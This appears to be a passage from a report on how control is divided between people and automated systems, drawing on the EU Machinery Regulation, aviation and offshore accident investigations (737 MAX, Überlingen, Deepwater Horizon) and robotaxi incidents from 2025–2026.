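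### Remote supervision under the Machinery Regulation

The regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which would include the 40 warehouse robots. It uses "supervisor" for the person this report calls an operator, who oversees such machines from a distance. A "supervisory function" must send her information and alert her to dangers that need her intervention. It may only let her stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to run unless this function is active.

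She may give these orders only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by video, and its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting a robot, but read literally it also applies to stopping one. That would be odd, because an operator who has lost the video has more reason than usual to stop the robot.

Under the regulation, the robot must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when an operator has given it an order. In the coat example, the operator looked at the video and sent the robot on its way. Her order would work if a fleet program had stopped the robot, but not if the robot's own person detector had, because an order to start can't switch the detector off. The regulation therefore requires something close to a binding override for dangers that the robot detects itself.

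Steering a robot by joystick goes beyond the three permitted orders. The regulation defines a driver as someone responsible for a machine's movement, including by remote control, so an operator who uses the joystick seems to become a driver and come under different rules. A remote-controlled machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control, a safety-related part develops a fault, or a regular confirmation signal fails to arrive in time.

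The regulation doesn't mention programs that oversee other machines and decide when to override them, but such a program would have to meet the general requirements for control systems. One of these bars the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard. A supervisory program could easily break this rule if it learned from thousands of false alarms to let robots come closer to people, as could an operator who relaxed the distance limit to clear a backlog.

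These requirements apply from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive applies until then. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) moved the date from 14 January, and Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026), which lists amendments up to August 2026, still gives 20 January.

Compliance may be difficult. Jean-Christophe Blaise of the French safety institute INRS writes in KAN's *Driverless mobile machines* that safety scanners can't cover every situation a moving machine may meet. He says safety still depends heavily on organisational measures, such as keeping the working area largely clear and training staff. If so, part of the protection comes from decisions about the floor plan, which no supervisor can make during an emergency.

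### Drivers and the Vienna Convention

Road law started from the opposite principle. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Inagaki and Sheridan saw the convention as a possible bar to binding overrides.

Two later amendments loosened this. The first, in force since 2016, accepts systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet international technical regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A system that the driver can't override is therefore acceptable if it meets the regulations. The second, in force since 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules, but only in the country where those rules apply.

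The law that led HAVEit's designers to let drivers reclaim control in every case has therefore changed, but some technical rules still give drivers this right. For example, the United Nations regulation on automatic emergency braking in cars requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking.

### Authority delegated in advance

In most of these systems, people choose beforehand what will trigger a change of control, and the machine applies that trigger, so neither the operator nor the machine decides during the emergency when control should change hands.

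| System | Trigger | Who sets it | Who can restore normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Recovery is about to become impossible | Designers and the Air Force | The pilot, at once |
| Simplex | The machine could leave the set of recoverable states | Engineers | The monitor, by a fixed rule |
| Plant shutdown system | A reading crosses a limit | Engineers | Staff, by a reset once it is safe |
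| Google's cooling | A command breaks a constraint, or the AI fails | Operators and engineers | Operators, who can also end AI control at any time |
| VDA 5050 robot | A person takes over locally | Nobody in advance | The person at the robot |

The robot in the last row is the exception, because a worker decides on the spot to take control of it. Its permissions still follow the pattern, since their expiry and fallback are set in advance.

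Inagaki defines adaptive allocation by its criteria for when and how control should shift. He contrasts this with a case in which pilots have prepared an automatic landing, but strong winds force them to switch to a runway that lacks the equipment for one. They have to fly the approach by hand. Control shifts, but not because of a criterion written in advance. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 studies, likewise describes adaptive automation as activating at a threshold chosen in the design.

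Delegating in advance changes who holds allocation authority. The supervisor acts without asking, but engineers in effect made the decision months earlier, with time to consult colleagues and test the result. The operator on duty may have had no part in it. If a trigger is too sensitive, she has to work with it until someone authorized to change it does so.

The method works only when engineers can define the danger beforehand by something measurable, such as pressure or distance, and when the response is nearly always safe. Saghafian and colleagues report that adaptive automation handles faults its designers anticipated well, while people are better at handling unexpected ones. A language model told to stop robots "if you need to" has no fixed trigger, so the safety record of Auto GCAS is not evidence that such an instruction works.

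A fixed trigger can also depend on an AI's judgement of whether its condition has been met. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift with an AI system that brakes when a collision is imminent. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise them as a person, and the brake does not engage.

Ståhl and Romani object that the EU has removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to carry the safeguards over into the Machinery Regulation. The regulation already puts safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour under its strictest assessment procedure. It also requires autonomous machines with such behaviour to record data about their software's safety decisions and keep it for a year. But the record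 is only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The provision does not entitle the forklift driver or her safety representative to see it, although they would want to know why the brake didn't engage.

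## Accident investigations in aviation and industry

After a serious accident in aviation or heavy industry, official investigators get records that a forklift driver might never see. Flight recorders and witness statements let them reconstruct, sometimes to the second, who controlled a machine and who believed they were in control. The people involved were also in real danger, unlike participants in laboratory studies.

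On the Boeing 737 MAX, software kept overriding the pilots. Over the German town of Überlingen, two crews on a collision course obeyed different authorities. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, people were unsure who could order an emergency disconnection from the well.

### The 737 MAX and the right to reclaim control

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose pointed too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor near the nose registered a steep angle to the oncoming air. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about ten seconds to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the original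 MCAS used only one on any flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain countered with the trim switches on his control column, which stopped the push, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them because the sensor still showed a steep angle. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

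The override was nominally reclaimable because the pilots could interrupt each push at once, but they regained control for only a few seconds at a time. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes MCAS as an undisclosed system. The crew therefore had to infer from the aircraft's behaviour that something was overriding them, while the same faulty sensor was setting off false warnings. Investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction (Euronews, 2019).

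The switcher in Chiou's robot trials also kept taking control back from its operator. Each round delayed the robot by a few seconds, whereas the aircraft could lose height each time.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They used the cutout switches and flew manually to Jakarta. Pilots could therefore regain control without knowing about MCAS, but this crew had help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, who was free to think about the problem. KNKT found that the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, and the airline did not fix the fault.

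After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator told pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved by itself. Less than five months later (an interval given in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*), Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A sensor had failed on this flight too. The crew flipped the switches, which were the only way to take control from the software, but this also cut off the electric motor they needed to undo what MCAS had already done. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

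The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once for each steep climb it detects, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. US regulators let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

The other sensor was working on both flights that crashed, so the new MCAS would have switched itself off because the two sensors disagreed. This is unusually good evidence that another design would have helped. Like the plant shutdown system that acts only if both of its sensors indicate danger, the new design makes missed takeovers more likely but false ones much less likely. That tradeoff makes sense here because a false activation can destroy the aircraft, while losing MCAS only makes it handle a little differently at steep angles. The redesign also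 lets pilots keep control once they take it back.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners can only give pilots instructions. When two aircraft are about to collide, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system is a last resort, since air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart.

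On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the final minute before the aircraft collided.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
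|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

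The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when TCAS told them to climb. A co-pilot with no official duties on the flight pointed this out. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller's second message seemed to confirm the decision to descend, although it also placed the other aircraft on the wrong side. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended at nearly the same rate until they collided, and all 71 people on board died.

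Before TCAS issued its commands, the controller clearly had the right to direct both aircraft. After that, the written rules conflicted on whether pilots should still follow the controller. One international procedure left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, while a technical annex contained a warning never to manoeuvre against a TCAS command. The Tupolev's manual also prohibited such manoeuvres, but elsewhere described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. The BFU called the rules incomplete and partly contradictory and listed them among the causes of the accident.

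The rules were clearer for controllers. Once an aircraft left its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Once he knew about the manoeuvre, he was not to interfere with it, but only the crew could tell him. The Boeing's co-pilot was away from his seat when the TCAS command came, and then the radio frequency was busy, so the crew did not report the manoeuvre until 23 seconds after the command. By then the controller had turned to another screen to deal with a delayed Airbus. He still believed he was directing both aircraft, but the Boeing was following TCAS.

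He was also working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision alert on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

### Which command takes precedence

Either plan could have worked on its own. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet while following the controller, so it would have passed safely beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had instead ignored both orders and stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet beneath it by descending at the rate TCAS first commanded.

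A rule of precedence that everyone knew would have prevented the collision only if it put TCAS ahead of the controller, because TCAS was giving both crews coordinated orders while the controller was speaking only to the Tupolev's crew. If the rule had put the controller first, the Tupolev's crew would still have descended on the controller's instruction, and the Boeing's crew would still have descended because their only order came from TCAS.

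Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it before, during or after the command. The United States already had this rule, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012). In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, amended its regulations to give the TCAS command precedence worldwide, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts.

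The rule still leaves the pilots some discretion. In the form that BFU proposed in 2004, they must follow a TCAS instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. If the instruction is to climb, they may refuse on safety grounds, but they may not descend. BFU accepted that in principle pilots should have the final decision, but argued that in these seconds they have nothing better than TCAS to base it on. They can't see what the other crew has been told, and at night they can hardly judge the other aircraft's height by eye.

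Even when there is a precedence rule, someone may not follow it. TCAS can reverse its commands if one crew goes the wrong way, but the version on these aircraft did so only once the aircraft that would be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. Both aircraft were descending together, so that never happened. Engineers changed this logic in a later version. The BFU also asked for equipment to notify controllers automatically of each TCAS command, so they would not have to rely on a radio call from a crew in the middle of an emergency.

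Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself, so the system takes control instead of instructing the pilot, and the pilot can take control back. This removes the delay while a pilot reacts. It might not have saved the Tupolev, because a captain who trusted the controller could have switched the autopilot off.

The same problem can occur on a warehouse floor. Suppose two robots are approaching a crossing, and the supervisor slows one and speeds up the other so that they don't collide. An operator watching only the second robot sees it accelerate towards the crossing and slows it down. Both robots now reach the crossing together. They would have been safe if she had left them alone or stopped both. Letting an operator override one machine is therefore risky when the supervisor is moving several as part of one plan. Her controls should either show her the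 whole plan or cancel all of it at once.

### Who could disconnect the Deepwater Horizon

The conflict at Überlingen was between a person and a machine, but people can also be unsure who among them has authority. In April 2010, the floating rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an oil well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Its owner, Transocean, had fitted it with an emergency disconnect system that could seal the well and free the rig to move away.

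The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had two commanders. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master, or captain, was in charge while it was travelling and in any emergency. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces this split to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig.

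At about 21:50 on 20 April, oil and gas burst from the well and exploded. The subsea supervisor, a specialist in the equipment on the seabed, came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting. The master told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. A BP representative at the control panel first said that the crew had closed the well, then told the supervisor to press the disconnect button. He pressed it and the panel lit up as it should, but there was no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel.

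About five minutes later the installation manager reached the bridge. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it, and gave the order. The supervisor replied that he had already pressed the button.

The Coast Guard found that the master did not know he had the authority to disconnect, and concluded that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) also finds that there was confusion over who could decide, but no indication that it was a cause of the accident. The Coast Guard had just criticised this administration for poor oversight of the rig, so the administration had a reason to play the problem down. Even so, the two findings are compatible. The confusion could well have delayed the decision without changing the outcome, because the disconnect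 button didn't work.

In the Administrator's view, the rig's manual explicitly gave the master ultimate authority. But the Administrator also reports that the manual made the installation manager responsible for the initial response to an uncontrolled release from the well. The accident was both a general emergency and an uncontrolled release, so either man could cite the manual to claim he was in charge. The supervisor testified that he did not need the master's permission. If he had believed he needed it and waited, the rig would have lost another five minutes.

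An automatic trigger would not have been enough either. According to the US agency that investigates chemical accidents (CSB, 2016), the explosion probably activated a separate system that was supposed to cut the pipe and seal the well automatically, but that system also failed. Changing who could order the disconnection would therefore probably not have saved the rig, unless somebody had acted before the explosions.

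The gas alarms are a better case for a different allocation. They sounded on the bridge, but the crew had to decide whether to shut down the engines, which could ignite gas. The officer who saw the alarms had the shutdown controls within reach but did not use them, because nobody had trained her to and she knew of no procedure that required it. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. In the model that compares warning with acting, the probability that the crew would respond to the warning was close to zero, which strongly favours letting the machine act.

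However, shutting down the engines on a false alarm could have let the rig drift and damage its connection to the well, because the engines powered the thrusters that held it in place. A designer would have to weigh that risk against the chance of an explosion, preferably long before any alarm sounded.

The crew had also disabled some of their automatic protection. They set certain gas detectors so that false alarms would not wake sleeping crew. They bypassed a system that cut the power to a drilling control panel if gas might get in, because it kept shutting the panel down when people held a door open. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The system was meant to be a binding override at the moment of danger, but people had disabled it years earlier to avoid false takeovers. They could have bypassed an automatic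 engine shutdown too if it had interrupted drilling every few weeks.

### Whether responsibility should decide authority

Many people think that whoever is responsible for the result should have the authority. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argued in the 1990s that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for a safe flight. Flemisch's similar rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority.

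One reason for this view is fairness, since it is wrong to blame an operator for something she had no power to change. Another is that people who must answer for a decision may take more care over it, much as the employee in Athey's model makes more effort when the decision is hers.

In her influential paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

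If she is right, the order in the responsibility argument can be reversed. The argument starts with the person who is responsible and gives that person authority, but an organisation can also give someone authority on paper, and blame will follow. Under operator approval, the warehouse operator has about three seconds to approve a stop. If she misses the prompt and a robot hits someone, the log will show that the supervisor detected the danger, proposed the right action and got no answer from her.

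The 737 MAX fits Elish's account fairly well. The pilots were responsible for the flight and had switches that could disable MCAS, which formally satisfied the responsibility argument. After the first crash, Boeing pointed out that an existing checklist would have led the crew to those switches, which shifted attention from the software to the pilots. But the official investigation identified nine contributing factors, which Creedy summarises as failings in design and certification combined with poor maintenance and pilot errors.

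The Überlingen collision is a counterexample to the argument from motivation. The Tupolev's captain had authority over his aircraft and a strong reason to use it well, since his own life depended on it. But he did not know that the other crew was receiving the opposite command, and more responsibility would not have changed that. It is better to give the decision to the person or system that has the relevant information, in this case TCAS, and to find another way to settle who answers for it.

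The controller's case is closer to what Elish describes. He was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but his employer had left him to watch two screens alone without a working telephone. BFU, whose task was to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame, named the staffing practice as a systemic cause. Others did blame him, and in 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

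Operators don't always take the blame for an accident. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and prosecutors eventually dropped the manslaughter charges against its two representatives on the rig. The moral crumple zone is therefore a risk that courts and investigators can reduce.

A weaker form of the responsibility argument still holds. It is unfair to hold an operator responsible unless she had real authority, and a switch doesn't give her that if she had never heard of the system it controls or had no time to reach it. Whoever designed the system or set the staffing should answer for what she could not control. To apply this after an accident, investigators need to know what the operator could see and how long she had to act. A log that records only the prompt and her failure to answer would leave out both.

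### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write about overrides that went wrong and cases in which nobody intervened in time, but they seldom count successful overrides. Tallies of pilots saved by automatic ground-collision avoidance include the successes but omit the failures.

This can make a good design look bad. In the earlier example of 100,000 warehouse checks, about 35 accidents still happened when the supervisor only warned the operator, and about 7 when it acted by itself. Suppose one in 200 of its 979 false stops also injured someone, perhaps because another robot ran into the one that had stopped. That would add about 5 accidents, for a total of 12, which is still only about a third as many as with warnings alone. But someone who read only the accident files would learn that the supervisor's overrides caused roughly 40% of the accidents, and might conclude that it should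 lose the power to act.

The files also omit most cases in which an operator recovered from a false takeover. The crew that flew the faulty 737 MAX to Jakarta recovered from one, and their flight became widely known because the aircraft crashed the next day. Three airline flights are known to have had this fault, and the crew regained control on one of them, but three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots in general would succeed.

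Whether another design would have helped is always partly a matter of judgement. The answer is fairly secure for the 737 MAX, where the second sensor's readings are on record, but much less so for the engine shutdown on Deepwater Horizon. The trade publication gCaptain complained in *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011) that many of the Coast Guard's findings rested on what "might have happened". Even a careful reconstruction can contain slips. *Final Report*, a later review, found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of BFU's report on Überlingen.

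Near misses could fill some of these gaps, but only if someone acts on them quickly. Albright describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board almost collided on 31 January 2001 after a controller contradicted TCAS. Nearly the same sequence of events led to the Überlingen collision 17 months later. According to MiGFlug, the Japanese investigators also asked ICAO to give TCAS precedence, but they published their report eleven days after that collision.

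## Robotaxi fleets that stopped or ignored instructions

Robotaxis have had several near misses since late 2025, many of them on video. They held up an ambulance, drove past a school bus, stranded passengers in traffic and entered closed roadworks. Most official findings are preliminary, so the evidence comes partly from company statements and news reports. The incidents are still relevant because these fleets carry paying passengers and a different part of the control arrangement failed each time.

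### What the car asks and the worker answers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its cars with nobody at the wheel. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance worker, who can see its camera feeds and a 3D picture of its surroundings. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car asking which lane is closed by an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site. In harder cases, the worker can propose a path, which the car checks against its sensor readings and can reject. The car does all the steering and braking itself.

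In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo adds that these workers do not watch the cars for signs of trouble. They wait in a pool, answer a car's question and return to the pool, usually within seconds. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and in most cases it solves it before the worker answers. Some questions are only a precaution, and a car may send one even when it could proceed confidently.

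This is a form of robot-gated intervention, except that the human supplies information instead of steering. The decisions divide like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of situation call for a question | The company, when it writes the software |
| Whether to ask now | The car |
| Which worker gets the question | The company's assignment system |
| What the answer is | The worker |
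| Whether to act on the answer | The car |
| Whether the fleet keeps running | The company |

In Santa Monica, a robotaxi braked by itself but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a worker in Michigan then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb.

Waymo has one tool that gives people more control. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. May Mobility's workers can only suggest or approve driving choices, while Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

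Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. The ratio can work as long as the cars' questions are short and don't all arrive at once.

### San Francisco: answers that came too late

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a worker a confirmation request before crossing. The blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, as in the overloaded warehouse, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

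According to the city's account, which the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) published after a hearing in March 2026, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Fortune had reported that Waymo ran hundreds of cars in the city, so the larger figure may count stops rather than separate cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

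Waymo suspended the service that evening and directed its cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that Waymo should have done this as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because the company could not cope with so many cars needing help at once.

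Waymo's explanation largely supports him. The company kept its fleet running after questions were coming in faster than people could answer them. A rival, Zoox, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. If Zoox used a fixed threshold, this would be a trigger set in advance, like those in aircraft and process plants, and wouldn't depend on a manager realising in time how bad things were.

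But the cars' software also contributed, because it made them request confirmation for something they could do on their own. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was new and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

A shortage of workers may not be the whole explanation either. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays compound, or the cars may have rejected everything the workers proposed. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A system that treats each car separately, like the scoring program in *Scaled Autonomy*, would struggle to clear such a jam.

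Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its driving software, given its emergency-hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It had also promised to send the cars information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there are for each remote worker.

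The case for fewer confirmations depends on how often a worker's answer changes what the car would have done. If workers nearly always agree with the car, the check usually achieves little, and it did a lot of harm that day. If they regularly prevent dangerous crossings, removing the check replaces one risk with another. Markey asked Waymo what share of requests led to a human changing the car's plan, but the company withheld the figure as a trade secret.

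### Austin: a wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

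All seven companies that Markey's office questioned had given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it is right about at least one type of question. If a worker proposes a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect. Waymo's letter refers to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. But when a car requests help identifying an object, its sensors have not settled what the object is, so it has little basis for rejecting the worker's answer. In Austin, the car proceeded because of the worker's answer, even though the final decision was formally the car's.

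Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* and argues that supplying a single input can be enough to make someone a driver. If regulators agreed, companies could no longer avoid the rules for remote drivers by calling the work advice.

Markey's office also asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the Waymo workers who need only a foreign licence are based in the Philippines, and Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

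The problem with school buses goes beyond one worker's mistake. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update because the cars could slow down or stop for a stopped school bus and then pass it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator is now examining whether the update worked. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating another Austin case, from 25 March 2026.

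Waymo could require a second worker to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. A wrong "Yes" delays the car by a minute or so, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. A second opinion would catch many individual mistakes, but it would also add requests, which would lengthen the queue during a blackout.

### Wuhan: a hundred cars at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, and could not move. Police said that reports began at 8:57 p.m., that nobody was injured, and that they suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

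Other details come from less official sources. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic police officer in a video published by a news outlet. The officer said that the doors could open but that some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some people were stuck in the cars for nearly two hours.

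A "system failure" could be a fault in the cars' software, the mobile network or a central computer. Blaming the network or a cloud service therefore goes beyond what police have confirmed. The cause was still under investigation in early April, and no final findings appear to be public.

The timing suggests a shared cause, because 100 cars are very unlikely to break down separately in one evening. If a central service failed, the cars may have simultaneously lost the ability to drive and the help that could have freed them. This dependence would be worse with remote driving than with remote advice, because a car that needs someone else to steer can't get out of the way when the link fails. The newsletter Changing Lanes includes Apollo Go among the Chinese companies that use remote driving, but the police statements don't connect this with the outage.

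American companies say their vehicles can manage without the link. Waymo's cars are supposed to find a place to pull over if they lose contact, and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck that gets no answer to a request would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. The Wuhan cars didn't get off the road and stopped in lanes of moving traffic, which is not a safe place to stop.

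A car at Level 4 of the industry's scale has to deal with its own failures, without a human ready to take over. Smith has spent years trying to get a stricter standard for this. He says a car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

China responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The suspension limits how many cars the next outage could stop, but does not by itself change how existing cars behave during one.

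### California: roadworks and a police line

In November 2026, by contrast, Waymo's cars kept going where people outside the company had closed the road. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (dates from Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo car approached the stopped line and edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars. Officers steered their cars into its path until it stopped advancing (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*).

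On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo had paused its freeway trips that month, updated the software and resumed in late July. Its June recall report described more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones.

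Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing there. It suspended freeway trips in its other markets, though *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it will keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. When the ban became public on 17 November, the DMV had set no date for a decision.

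People with the right to close a road can do so with a row of cones or a line of patrol cars, but a driverless car can follow that order only if its software recognises it. The car on Interstate 280 may have detected only a queue with a gap in it. If so, it didn't disobey the police in any ordinary sense, but the officers had no more control over it than if it had. They had to block it physically, and the Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards.

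### Orders from outside the company

Police officers can sometimes move a single stationary robotaxi by driving it themselves. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a shooting in Austin where a police officer, rather than a remote worker, got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way.

In larger emergencies, local emergency officials in California can send a company an electronic order to clear an area, under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter. Companies must also respond to calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to SFist's *Authorities Can Fine Driverless Cars,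 Deploy Emergency Geofencing Starting July 1* (2026).

The state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires the person who answers the phone to know the situation of all the company's cars on public roads and be able to immobilise a car. This override goes beyond the role that Waymo describes for most of its remote workers, because it must work even when the car has not sent a request for help.

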